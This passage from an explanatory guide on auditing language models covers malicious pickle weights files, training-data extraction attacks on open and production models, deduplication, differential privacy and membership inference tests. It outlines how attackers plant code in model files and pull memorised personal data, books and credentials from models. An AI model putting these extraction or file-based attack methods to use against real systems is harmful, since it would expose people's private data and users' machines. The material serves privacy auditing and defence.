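Other detectors look for different patterns. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, studied 7,895 glitch tokens and built a tool that searches for clusters of them among the embeddings. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examines the opposite problem, groups of related words that were unusually frequent in training. Its method looks for the strongest patterns in the output embeddings, and it found ethically concerning groups of words in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method infers frequency from the weights, so an analyst should treat such a group as a reason to search the training data, if it is available.

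### Weights files that run code

A weights file can be dangerous before anyone uses the model. Many files for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, rely on pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can import a Python function and call it with arguments from the file. An ordinary model file uses such calls to rebuild its tables of numbers. An attacker can instead name the function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command that steals passwords. The command runs as soon as someone loads the file, with that person's access rights.

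A scanner reads the instructions without running them and checks the functions that the file would import against a list. A list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function that was left off it. A list of permitted functions catches more attacks but also blocks harmless models that need an unusual function. A scanner can also miss an attack in a damaged file, because it may expect a complete file and stop with an error. Python runs the instructions in order, so a command near the start runs even if the rest of the file is broken.

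In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a scanner called MalHug for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The scanner covered over 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, and found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset-loading scripts. Some gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and others stole passwords from the browser.

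That is about one malicious model in 7,700, and the true rate is higher if MalHug missed any. With so few malicious models, even a scanner with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise mostly false alarms, so someone still has to read the flagged instructions.

In *PickleBall* (2025), Kellas and colleagues report that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that existing scanners both flagged harmless models and missed known malicious ones. Their tool uses a library's source code to identify which functions its models need, and blocks all others during loading. It rejected every malicious model in their dataset but failed to load about 20% of the harmless ones.

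The simplest protection is a format such as safetensors, which stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. If the hospital in the earlier example can get its base model only as a pickle file, the analyst can scan the file, load it on an isolated machine without passwords or patient data, and save the weights as safetensors. The conversion removes any code hidden in the pickle file, but it copies the weights exactly, so a backdoor in the model's behaviour would remain. The analyst should also read any Python scripts that come with the model, because those can run code whatever format the weights are in.

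## Measuring how much training data a model reproduces

A model's weights can contain memorised training text. To measure how much of this text the model can reproduce, an analyst has the model generate text and compares the output with a corpus.

In discoverable extraction, the analyst splits a training passage in two, prompts the model with the first part (the prefix), and checks whether it continues with the exact second part (the suffix). Researchers commonly use 50 tokens for each part. A test of this kind produced the reproduction rates for email addresses in the Pile. The method suits a developer who wants to know the worst case, because few people will have better prompts than the training text.

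An outsider usually doesn't have a model's training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore takes its prompts from other sources and uses the training data only to check the output. This measures how much of the data an outsider could extract.

They compared the two tests on 16,647 passages from the Pile, using the model GPT-Neo 6B.

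| | Came out with unrelated prompts | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Came out after its own prefix | 1,799 | 3,211 |
| Did not | 618 | 11,019 |

The model reproduced 5,010 passages when given their own prefix, and it also reproduced 36% of these without the prefix. The 5,010 are 30% of this sample, but the usual rate over a whole training set is nearer 1%. The prefix test also missed about a quarter of the passages that an outsider could extract (618 of 2,417), so it doesn't give a true upper limit on what an outsider could extract. Nasr and colleagues suspect this is because the test tried only one continuation per prefix.

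### Matching outputs to a corpus

Checking a model's output for training data used to take a lot of manual work. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a 2021 conference paper, prompted GPT-2 with short pieces of web text and searched Google for the output. The researchers confirmed about 600 memorised examples, roughly 0.00001% of the training data. This figure depends more on how much output they could check than on how much GPT-2 had memorised.

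Nasr and colleagues automated the search. They prompted 17 models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens with each model. They looked up the output in a suffix array, an index that lists every position in a corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Because the index is sorted, a computer can halve the search range at each step, so a lookup in a corpus with a trillion positions takes only about 40 comparisons.

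A short match can happen by chance. Nasr and colleagues compared the corpus with news articles written after its collection and, apart from direct quotations, found no shared run of more than 25 tokens. To be safe, they doubled that length and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. They also discarded repetitive output, such as blank space and lists of numbers.

Common text can pass both filters. A model that outputs a software licence has memorised it, but this reveals nothing private. An analyst looking for private data should therefore count the unrelated documents that contain each match and set aside matches that appear in many.

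The prompt can also produce false matches. If it contains 30 tokens of a training passage and the analyst searches the prompt and output together, the model needs to generate only the next 20 tokens to produce a 50-token match. The analyst should search only the output.

The 50-token rule doesn't work for much shorter items, such as phone numbers. For these, the analyst needs a list of targets and a control for guessing, as in the hospital's extraction test.

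The last thing to settle is what to count. A model that outputs one licence a thousand times has revealed only one licence, so the number of distinct strings is more informative than the share of output that matches. These are some of the results for a billion tokens of output:

| Model | Share of output that matched | Distinct 50-token strings | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 0.135% | 165,628 | 0.7 million |
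| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.220% | 591,475 | 3.6 million |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.8 million |
| Falcon 40B | 0.122% | 199,520 | 1.3 million |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.789% | 2,934,762 | 16.7 million |

The strings overlap, so a single copied passage of 100 tokens contains 51 of them. This means the 165,628 strings from GPT-2 aren't directly comparable with the 600 examples from 2021, though the automated search clearly found far more.

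The developers of GPT-2, Falcon and LLaMA hadn't published their full training data, so Nasr and colleagues checked these models' output against nine terabytes of text from four public corpora. A long match is good evidence that the model memorised the text, but a passage missing from the corpora may still come from the training data. The results are therefore lower bounds, and a model can look safer than another because the corpora cover less of its training data. That probably doesn't explain Falcon's low rate, since one of the four corpora was part of Falcon's training data.

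### Estimating what the search missed

The number of distinct training strings a model reproduces keeps growing as it generates more text. After a billion tokens, the smaller Pythia-1.4B had reproduced more of them than GPT-Neo 6B, but after far more output GPT-Neo 6B was ahead. A count therefore means little unless the analyst also reports how much text the model generated.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking N fish, catching K fish later, and counting the L marked ones among them. The estimate is NK/L. The same formula can estimate how many memorised strings a model can output. If two runs each produce 500 memorised strings and 50 are in both, the estimate is 5,000. But the formula assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, and a model outputs some strings far more often than others. The frequent strings turn up in both runs, which makes L too large and the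 estimate too low.

The Good–Turing estimator copes better with this. It takes the chance that the next memorised string will be new as roughly

strings seen exactly once ÷ all memorised strings seen, counting repeats

Suppose a run produces 1,000 matches, made up of 700 strings seen once, 120 seen twice and 20 seen three times. The chance that the next match is new is about 70%, so the search is far from complete. Nasr and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of this calculation to get the estimated totals in the table, but these were still too low. They estimated 3.6 million strings for GPT-Neo 6B, then found more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much output.

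### Extraction as a probability

Most tests of discoverable extraction use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. It gives the same answer every time, so a single query settles the matter. Real users usually get sampled answers, which vary from one query to the next. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. If one sample reproduces a passage with probability p, the chance that n independent samples reproduce it at least once is

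1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001, one sample succeeds 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it reaches 95% with about 3,000. If a service allows each user only 100 attempts, a single user has a 9.5% chance, but if a thousand users try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 63%.

An analyst who can see the model's probabilities can calculate p without sampling. It is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given the text before it, and one pass through the model computes them all. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. An analyst without access to the probabilities has to sample, and a passage with p = 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts.

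Greedy decoding can miss passages that sampling easily reproduces. Suppose a model is almost certain of 49 tokens in a suffix but gives the remaining one a probability of 40% and another token 60%. Greedy decoding always picks the other token and never reproduces the passage, while sampling reproduces it in about 40% of attempts. Hayes and colleagues show an example from Pythia 12B in which every token of the suffix was the model's top choice except the 37th, which was its second choice. Greedy decoding chose a different token there, but sampling had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

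In a test on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B, while repeated sampling extracted up to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling.

Greedy decoding can instead overstate the risk when an attacker samples only a few times. If each of a suffix's 50 tokens is the model's top choice with a probability of 87%, greedy decoding produces the suffix every time, but sampling produces it only about once in 1,000 attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages that an attacker had at least an even chance of extracting matched the greedy rate only with more than 17 samples per passage.

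With enough samples, a model might produce a passage by luck. As a control, Hayes and colleagues used 10,000 emails from 2007 that were not in the training set. Of these emails, 0.3% had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 samples each, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages.

All these figures count exact copies only, so a suffix with one changed comma is a failure.

### Few matches from a production chatbot

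In 2023, Nasr and colleagues first tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and found that only 0.02% of 50 million generated tokens belonged to a match, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training. A different way of prompting raised the rate about 150-fold. For $200 in query fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training examples, the longest over 4,000 characters, including personal details of dozens of people.

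The low first result therefore showed only that one kind of prompt had failed. The larger number was also an undercount. The model produced more than 93% of the strings only once, so most further matches would have been new. Nasr and colleagues estimated that a bigger budget would yield over ten times as many strings.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of this work, describes two extraction methods and reports recovering thousands of training examples from commercial models. Developers have since replaced these models, so the counts don't apply to current products. But a later model that yields nothing under the old prompts may still reproduce training data under new ones, as ChatGPT did after the first test.

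### Books in open-weight models

An average over a corpus can hide a work that a model has memorised almost completely. If a model has memorised one book in 200 from start to finish and nothing from the others, its average extraction rate is about 0.5%.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They took a 100-token passage starting every ten characters in each book, gave the model the first half as a prefix, and computed the probability that it would produce the second half, the suffix. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. They then measured coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall in at least one extracted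 suffix.

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, reproduced about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3%.

| Minimum probability | *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.89% | 25.48% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 75.44% | 15.00% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 43.26% | 4.40% | 0.12% |

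High coverage doesn't mean that the model can generate the whole book in one continuous run, because each prefix already contains 50 tokens of the true text. Cooper and colleagues tested this separately and generated nearly all of *Harry Potter* with Llama 3.1 70B, starting from only the first few words. The result scored 0.992 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect copy. They describe this as an extreme case.

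Most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage. Heavily memorised books are probably rarer in the full Books3 collection, because the researchers picked only half of the 200 at random. The other half included popular titles that they expected models to have memorised.

Measured coverage also depends on the length of the prefix. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage on Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token ones. An analyst who tests the hospital's model using only the line before each phone number as the prefix may get a similarly low result.

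Cooper and colleagues checked for chance matches by running the same test on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In one of these books, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around one in 10 quadrillion.

A second control used Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It still reproduced four parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech. Phi 4 had almost certainly seen these elsewhere. Extracting a famous quotation is therefore evidence that the training data included the quotation, but not that it included a particular book containing it.

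The 0.1% threshold may also make some passages look harder to extract than they are. It implies a thousand attempts per passage, but Cooper and colleagues note that searching for the most probable whole sequence, instead of the most probable next token, can often find a near-exact copy on the first try.

Commercial models can also reproduce books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four such models. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, continued a book's text when asked, though extraction did not always succeed.

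### Credentials and guessable passwords

A long random API key in a model's output is good evidence of memorisation, because the model has practically no chance of guessing it. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, report recovering credentials from three deployed systems, across OpenAI and Claude Code, that returned only text. Hiding a model's probabilities is therefore not a sufficient defence. The result doesn't measure how many keys such systems have memorised, and the larger controlled tests used models that the researchers had deliberately trained on API keys.

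A common password is much weaker evidence that a model is reproducing its training data. Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, fine-tuned a model on customer-support messages mixed with the first 200 entries of a well-known list of leaked passwords, and recovered 37 of them (18.5%). One was "1234567890", which a model could easily produce without having seen it during fine-tuning. An analyst should try the same prompts on the model before fine-tuning, or check how many of the next 200 passwords on the list the model also produces. Training also used an unusually high 200 passes over the data to encourage memorisation, so 18.5% isn't a realistic leakage rate for a customer-support model.

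### How repetition changes leakage

Repeated text is easier to extract, but repeated text in a web corpus also tends to be famous or formulaic. To isolate the effect of repetition, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between one and 50 times each. They then prompted four small models with the text before each item. Without any protection, greedy decoding recovered these shares:

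| Model | Once | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

The near-zero rates for items inserted once suggest that the models couldn't produce the items from context alone. Different items appeared at each frequency, so Noor and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 items at every frequency. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten.

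How much repetition a model tolerates depends on its training settings. In the table, Gemma-3 and VaultGemma appear to tolerate far more than the other two models, but in another set of runs, with settings chosen separately for each model, extraction of items inserted ten times reached 93.6% for Gemma-3 and 95.8% for VaultGemma. Even items inserted once were extracted from Gemma-3 in about 30% of cases, with wide variation between runs. A developer therefore can't take a safe number of repetitions from this study and apply it to another model or training run.

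VaultGemma's developers trained it with differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of each training example. This protected the original training data but not the data that Noor and colleagues added later.

### Does deduplication reduce leakage?

These results support removing duplicates before training. Noor and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Kandpal and colleagues that found a strong relationship between how often a sequence appears in training data and how often a model reproduces it. But a comparison of total leakage by Nasr and colleagues is less encouraging. They tested two sizes of Pythia, each in one version trained on the original Pile and another trained on a deduplicated Pile.

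| Model | Distinct strings, original data | Distinct strings, deduplicated data |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 811,384 | 837,582 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,281,172 | 1,313,758 |

The deduplicated versions leaked about 3% more. This is consistent with the experiments on repetition, because a total can stay the same while the most repeated passages become harder to extract and others become easier. A deduplicated corpus is also smaller, so a developer who trains for the same number of steps trains on each remaining text more often.

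Deduplication may also miss the repetitions that matter most. If a patient has 50 different discharge letters with the same phone number, a program that removes duplicate documents will keep all 50. The hospital's analyst should count how often each identifier occurs, using the list from the first scan, and replace or remove the most repeated ones before training.

### What differential privacy achieved in tests

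Differential privacy comes with a guarantee, which deduplication doesn't. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. For any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less any one example can affect the result. The usual method, DP-SGD, computes how each example would change the weights, limits the size of that change (clipping), and adds random noise.

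Noor and colleagues compared unprotected training, clipping alone, and DP-SGD with ε = 5. For each model and kind of training, they made 2,400 extraction attempts, covering all 800 items in each of three training runs. The last two columns give accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Model | Extracted, no protection | Extracted, clipping | Extracted, DP-SGD | MNLI accuracy, no protection | MNLI accuracy, DP-SGD |
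|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 831 | 364 | 0 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,096 | 691 | 0 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 175 | 218 | 0 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 129 | 109 | 0 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Clipping alone reduced leakage in some models but increased it in Gemma-3. DP-SGD reduced the total number of successful attempts from 2,231 out of 9,600 to zero, and drawing ten random samples per item also produced no successes.

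Noor and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove extraction is impossible. Most of the 9,600 attempts would have failed even without protection, and only 80 distinct items appeared 50 times. By the rule of thumb from the hospital example, no hits among 80 items is compatible with a true extraction rate of nearly 4%. Ten samples would also miss an item with p = 0.001 about 99% of the time.

The guarantee is weaker than the measured result. With ε = 5, one example can make an outcome up to e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely. An item that appears in 50 examples gets practically no formal protection, because the limit for all 50 is e²⁵⁰. A hospital that wants a guarantee for each patient has to treat all of a patient's letters as one unit when it sets up the training.

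The protection greatly reduced accuracy. Guessing on MNLI scores about 33%, so the protected VaultGemma had learned nothing useful for that task and would be expected to leak little anyway. Better settings can reduce the loss. In the runs with settings chosen for each model, Gemma-2's accuracy fell by 8 percentage points instead of 13, from 87.2% to 79.2%, and the attacks still extracted nothing.

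Removing memorised data after training has a similar drawback. Marinelli and Eckhoff edited the weights of their model until it no longer reproduced any of the 37 passwords, but its accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia text fell from 40% to 10%. A gentler edit kept accuracy at 32% but left five passwords recoverable. They measured accuracy on only a handful of texts, so these percentages are rough.

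In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) propose changing the output probabilities instead. Their method combines two models so that text only one of them has memorised becomes unlikely. For each next token, it keeps the few largest changes that fine-tuning made and resets the rest to the base model's values. They report strong protection with no observable loss of quality and, under certain assumptions, a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn. The protection applies only when people use the combined system, so it wouldn't help a hospital that gives a partner the fine-tuned weights.

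## Testing whether particular data was used in training

If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is good evidence that it trained on the passage, but models reproduce only a small part of their training data. A membership test uses subtler evidence. For example, a model may predict a text slightly better than it would have without training on it.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presents an early test for whether a classifier was trained on a particular record. The researchers trained a second model to recognise how a target's predictions on its training inputs differ from its predictions on other inputs, and tried this method on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where membership in the training data alone reveals that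 someone was a patient.

### The hypothesis and its null distribution

In the notation of *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), a test for a single record x chooses between

H₀: x ∉ D_train and H₁: x ∈ D_train

Here D_train is the training set, and H₀ is the null hypothesis that it doesn't contain x. The analyst computes a score for x and compares it with the null distribution, the distribution of scores when H₀ is true. The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high under H₀. An analyst who rejects H₀ only when p is at most 0.01 will wrongly flag at most 1% of non-members.

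That error rate holds only if the null distribution is right. Strictly, the null distribution should describe how x scores on models trained in the same way on similar data, but without x. Training that many models often takes too much compute, so analysts commonly use the target model's scores on other records it didn't train on. This substitute works only if those records are exchangeable with x, meaning that if x is also a non-member, its score should differ from theirs only by chance.

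For a collection of records, the null hypothesis H₀ is that training included none of them. Rejecting H₀ implies that training included some of them, but does not show which ones.

### Why easy text fools a loss score

A model's loss on a text is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave each token. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the simplest test flags any text with a low loss. Suppose the hospital's analyst could measure the loss on two discharge letters with and without training on them:

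| Letter | Loss without training on it | Loss after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Unusual case | 3.0 | 2.0 |

A loss threshold of 1.5 flags the standard letter whether or not it was in the training data, and never flags the unusual one. But training changed the loss on the unusual letter ten times as much as it changed the loss on the standard one.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, measured this problem on an image classifier, using its 25,000 training images and 25,000 others. The loss test was right for 60% of the images. But of the 1% with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, so a very low loss was no evidence of membership. A very high loss was good evidence against membership, since all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members.

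Several cheap corrections try to allow for how predictable a text is:

- The reference test subtracts the loss of a different model on the same text.
- The zlib test divides the loss by the size of the text after compression.
- Min-K% averages only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, since even a dull text has a few surprising words.
- The neighbourhood test subtracts the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text.

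A newer correction uses entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a multiple λ of the average entropy from the loss. Suppose two texts both have a loss of 2.0, but their entropies are 2.0 and 3.0. With λ = 0.5, their scores are 1.0 and 0.5. The second text's lower score is stronger evidence that it was in the training data, because the model predicted it as well as the first despite being less certain on average.

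### Calibration with shadow models

The most direct correction is to measure how training on a record changes its score. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper, has four steps:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Take the probability p that each model gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)). These converted scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
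3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. Compute the target model's score φ and compare how well the two distributions explain it.

The result is a likelihood ratio:

Λ = p(φ | N(μ_in, σ_in²)) / p(φ | N(μ_out, σ_out²))

Each N is a normal distribution with the mean and variance from step 3. A ratio of 20 means the score is 20 times as likely if the record was a member as if it was not.

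Here are two medical scans, with a standard deviation of 1 for every distribution.

| Scan | Mean score with it | Mean score without it | Target's score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.08 |

The target gives the correct label a probability of 97% for the unusual scan and 99.6% for the ordinary one. A loss test would therefore rank the ordinary scan as the more likely member, even though its ratio is close to 1 and so provides almost no evidence either way.

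The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that a threshold on the exact likelihood ratio finds as many training-set members as possible at any given false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces each model to a single score and assumes the scores are normally distributed.

An offline version needs less computation because it trains only the models without the record, so the analyst can prepare them before knowing which records to test. It computes how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. The unusual scan's score is 2.5 standard deviations above its non-member mean, and a non-member would score at least that high by chance about 0.6% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version's detection rate was at most 20% lower than the full version's.

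Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with the loss test on two image datasets and one text dataset. Detection here means the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training data | Accuracy, loss test | Accuracy, LiRA | Detection, loss test | Detection, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 63.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 82.6% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 | 50.0% | 65.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

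On the image datasets, the two tests have similar accuracy but very different detection rates. Accuracy can hide a serious leak because it is an average. A test that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else threatens the privacy of the people it identifies. Its accuracy is only 50.05%, the same as that of a harmless test that is right 50.05% of the time for each person.

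LiRA needs many training runs, 256 for each dataset in the table. The hospital can realistically do this by repeating its fine-tuning on random halves of the letters, but someone testing a large commercial model usually can't. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of test loss to training loss. Monitoring this ratio is quicker for a developer than running the attack, but the ratio describes the model as a whole and can't show that an individual record is safe.

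### The effect of rare members

Suppose an analyst tests 10,000 documents, of which 1% are members, and the test detects 20% of those members. Its precision depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 99 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 20 | about 10 | 67% |

The same calculation applies to a single likelihood ratio. If 1 in 100 candidate scans is a member, the odds before the test are 1 to 99. The unusual scan's ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 99, or a probability of 17%.

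Published experiments often use equal numbers of members and non-members. With that balance, the test in the first row would have a precision of 95%, but that figure would be very inaccurate for a web crawl.

A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also misses more members, so moving the threshold doesn't turn the first row into the second. On WikiText-103, LiRA found only 1.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, so its precision would be about 12% if 1% of the examples tested were members. By the 3/n rule, showing that a false-positive rate is as low as 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 non-members without a false alarm.

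### When the comparison group gives the answer away

These tests assume that members and non-members differ only in whether the model was trained on them. Researchers studying large language models have often broken this assumption by taking members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, as in WikiMIA.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, showed how much this matters. They ran five tests (the loss test and the four corrections listed above) on Pythia models, with members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its held-out test set. Outside the GitHub data, no test had an AUC above 0.6. They then changed the non-members and kept the same model, with 12 billion parameters. For the reference test on Wikipedia articles, the results were:

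| Non-members | AUC |
|---|---|
| Articles from the Pile's test set | 0.579 |
| Only those sharing few seven-word sequences with the training data | 0.677 |
| Articles created from August 2023 onwards | 0.796 |

The model was the same in every row, so the rise from 0.579 to 0.796 came entirely from the choice of non-members. On average, the newer articles shared 13.9% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. For the original non-members, Duan and colleagues report 39.3% in one place and 32.5% in another, both far higher. The middle row shows that removing near-duplicates too aggressively from the non-members can create the same problem even without a difference in date.

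*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that simple classifiers with no access to the model reliably separate members from non-members in existing evaluations. It concludes that published tests may extract no real membership information and that nobody should rely on them to detect copyright infringement or to check whether a model has forgotten data. Maricato's word-count classifier for WikiMIA is a later example of a classifier that works without the model.

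A baseline like this takes little compute to run, but the analyst should measure its AUC on texts it was not trained on. If the baseline has an AUC of 0.85 and the membership test has an AUC of 0.80, the test's result is not evidence of membership. A baseline AUC near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, because a better classifier might find a difference that word counts miss.

Duan and colleagues suggest two likely causes for the low scores in the fair comparison. First, developers train language models on huge datasets, usually for about one pass, so a single document leaves little trace. In a separate set of models, the tests worked better with more passes. Second, texts often share wording. When a third of an unseen article already appears in fragments in the training data, the distinction between member and non-member becomes unclear.

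### Strong attacks on larger models

When tests that use little compute perform poorly, the data may still have left a trace in the model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) therefore scaled LiRA up to language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. Comparing models trained with and without the same text avoids the problem of mismatched dates.

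The attack worked, so pretraining leaves a detectable trace, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. If member and non-member scores were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.7 would mean finding about 6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The real distributions may differ, and some records may be much more exposed than others. Hayes and colleagues also found that the relationship between attack success and other privacy measures was less simple than earlier work had suggested.

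I think this is the best available guide to what a membership test can do against a pretrained model. It shows what a developer could do, though, because an outsider can't train the reference models. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and commercial models may leak more or less.

### Why a membership score isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider a writer or publisher who wants to prove to a court that a company trained a model on their work. A test result is convincing evidence only if the test would rarely give the same result for a model that hadn't trained on the work. Measuring how often that happens requires such models, which the writer or publisher can't make because the rest of the training set is secret and retraining a large model is too expensive.

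Other books aren't a sound substitute, however carefully the publisher chooses them. A novel may have a low loss because reviews quote it or because its style is common, and the publisher can't rule out either explanation by testing a different novel.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flagged records that were not used in training but closely resembled one that was. They describe how a company accused of using sensitive records could cite this high error rate in court. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which of those records it was trained on.

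Duan and colleagues found the opposite error when they replaced even one token of a training text with a random one, which usually made the tests classify the text as a non-member. The two findings are compatible because a natural near-copy is easy to predict, while a random token is not. A paraphrase of a private record can matter as much as the original to an auditor worried about leaked information.

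Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence instead: extraction of the data itself, watermarks in the training data, and membership tests on random canaries.

### Random canaries

In a canary test, the data owner creates the null distribution. Before publishing a page, the owner generates 1,000 random strings of the same form, puts one chosen at random on the page and keeps the other 999 private. Later, the owner ranks all 1,000 by a suspect model's loss on each. If the model never trained on the published string, every string is equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the published one has exactly a 0.1% chance of ranking first.

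This false-positive rate holds regardless of how the model works or what else was in its training data, as long as the owner chooses the canary at random and keeps the alternatives out of public view. An owner can also combine results from several canaries. If an owner publishes ten independent canaries and five of them rank in the top tenth of their own lists, the chance of a result at least this strong from a model that wasn't trained on them is about 0.16%.

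The detection rate has no such guarantee. A string that appears once may leave no trace in the model, and repeating it on many pages makes it easier for a developer to notice and filter out. The owner also has to hide the string from readers and add it before the model is trained, so the method can't help with a model that already exists. A positive result shows only that the model trained on the string, which the developer may have got from another site that had copied the page.

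### Natural identifiers

Some web pages contain random strings, such as cryptographic hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses these strings as ready-made canaries. Their formats are public, so an analyst can generate any number of new strings in the same formats after the model's release.

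The test takes 100 identifiers from the suspect dataset and generates 127 alternatives for each. It computes several membership scores for every string, combines them with a classifier, and ranks each real identifier among its alternatives. If the identifiers weren't in the training data, the ranks should be evenly spread. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread and gives a p-value, for which the cutoff was 0.01.

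They tried this on three Pythia models and one OLMo model with public training data. All 31 tests on training data gave p-values of 0.0031 or less. The seven tests on other data gave values from 0.066 to 0.963, so none was a false positive. But seven tests are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because even if they were independent, their results would be compatible with a true rate of up to 35%.

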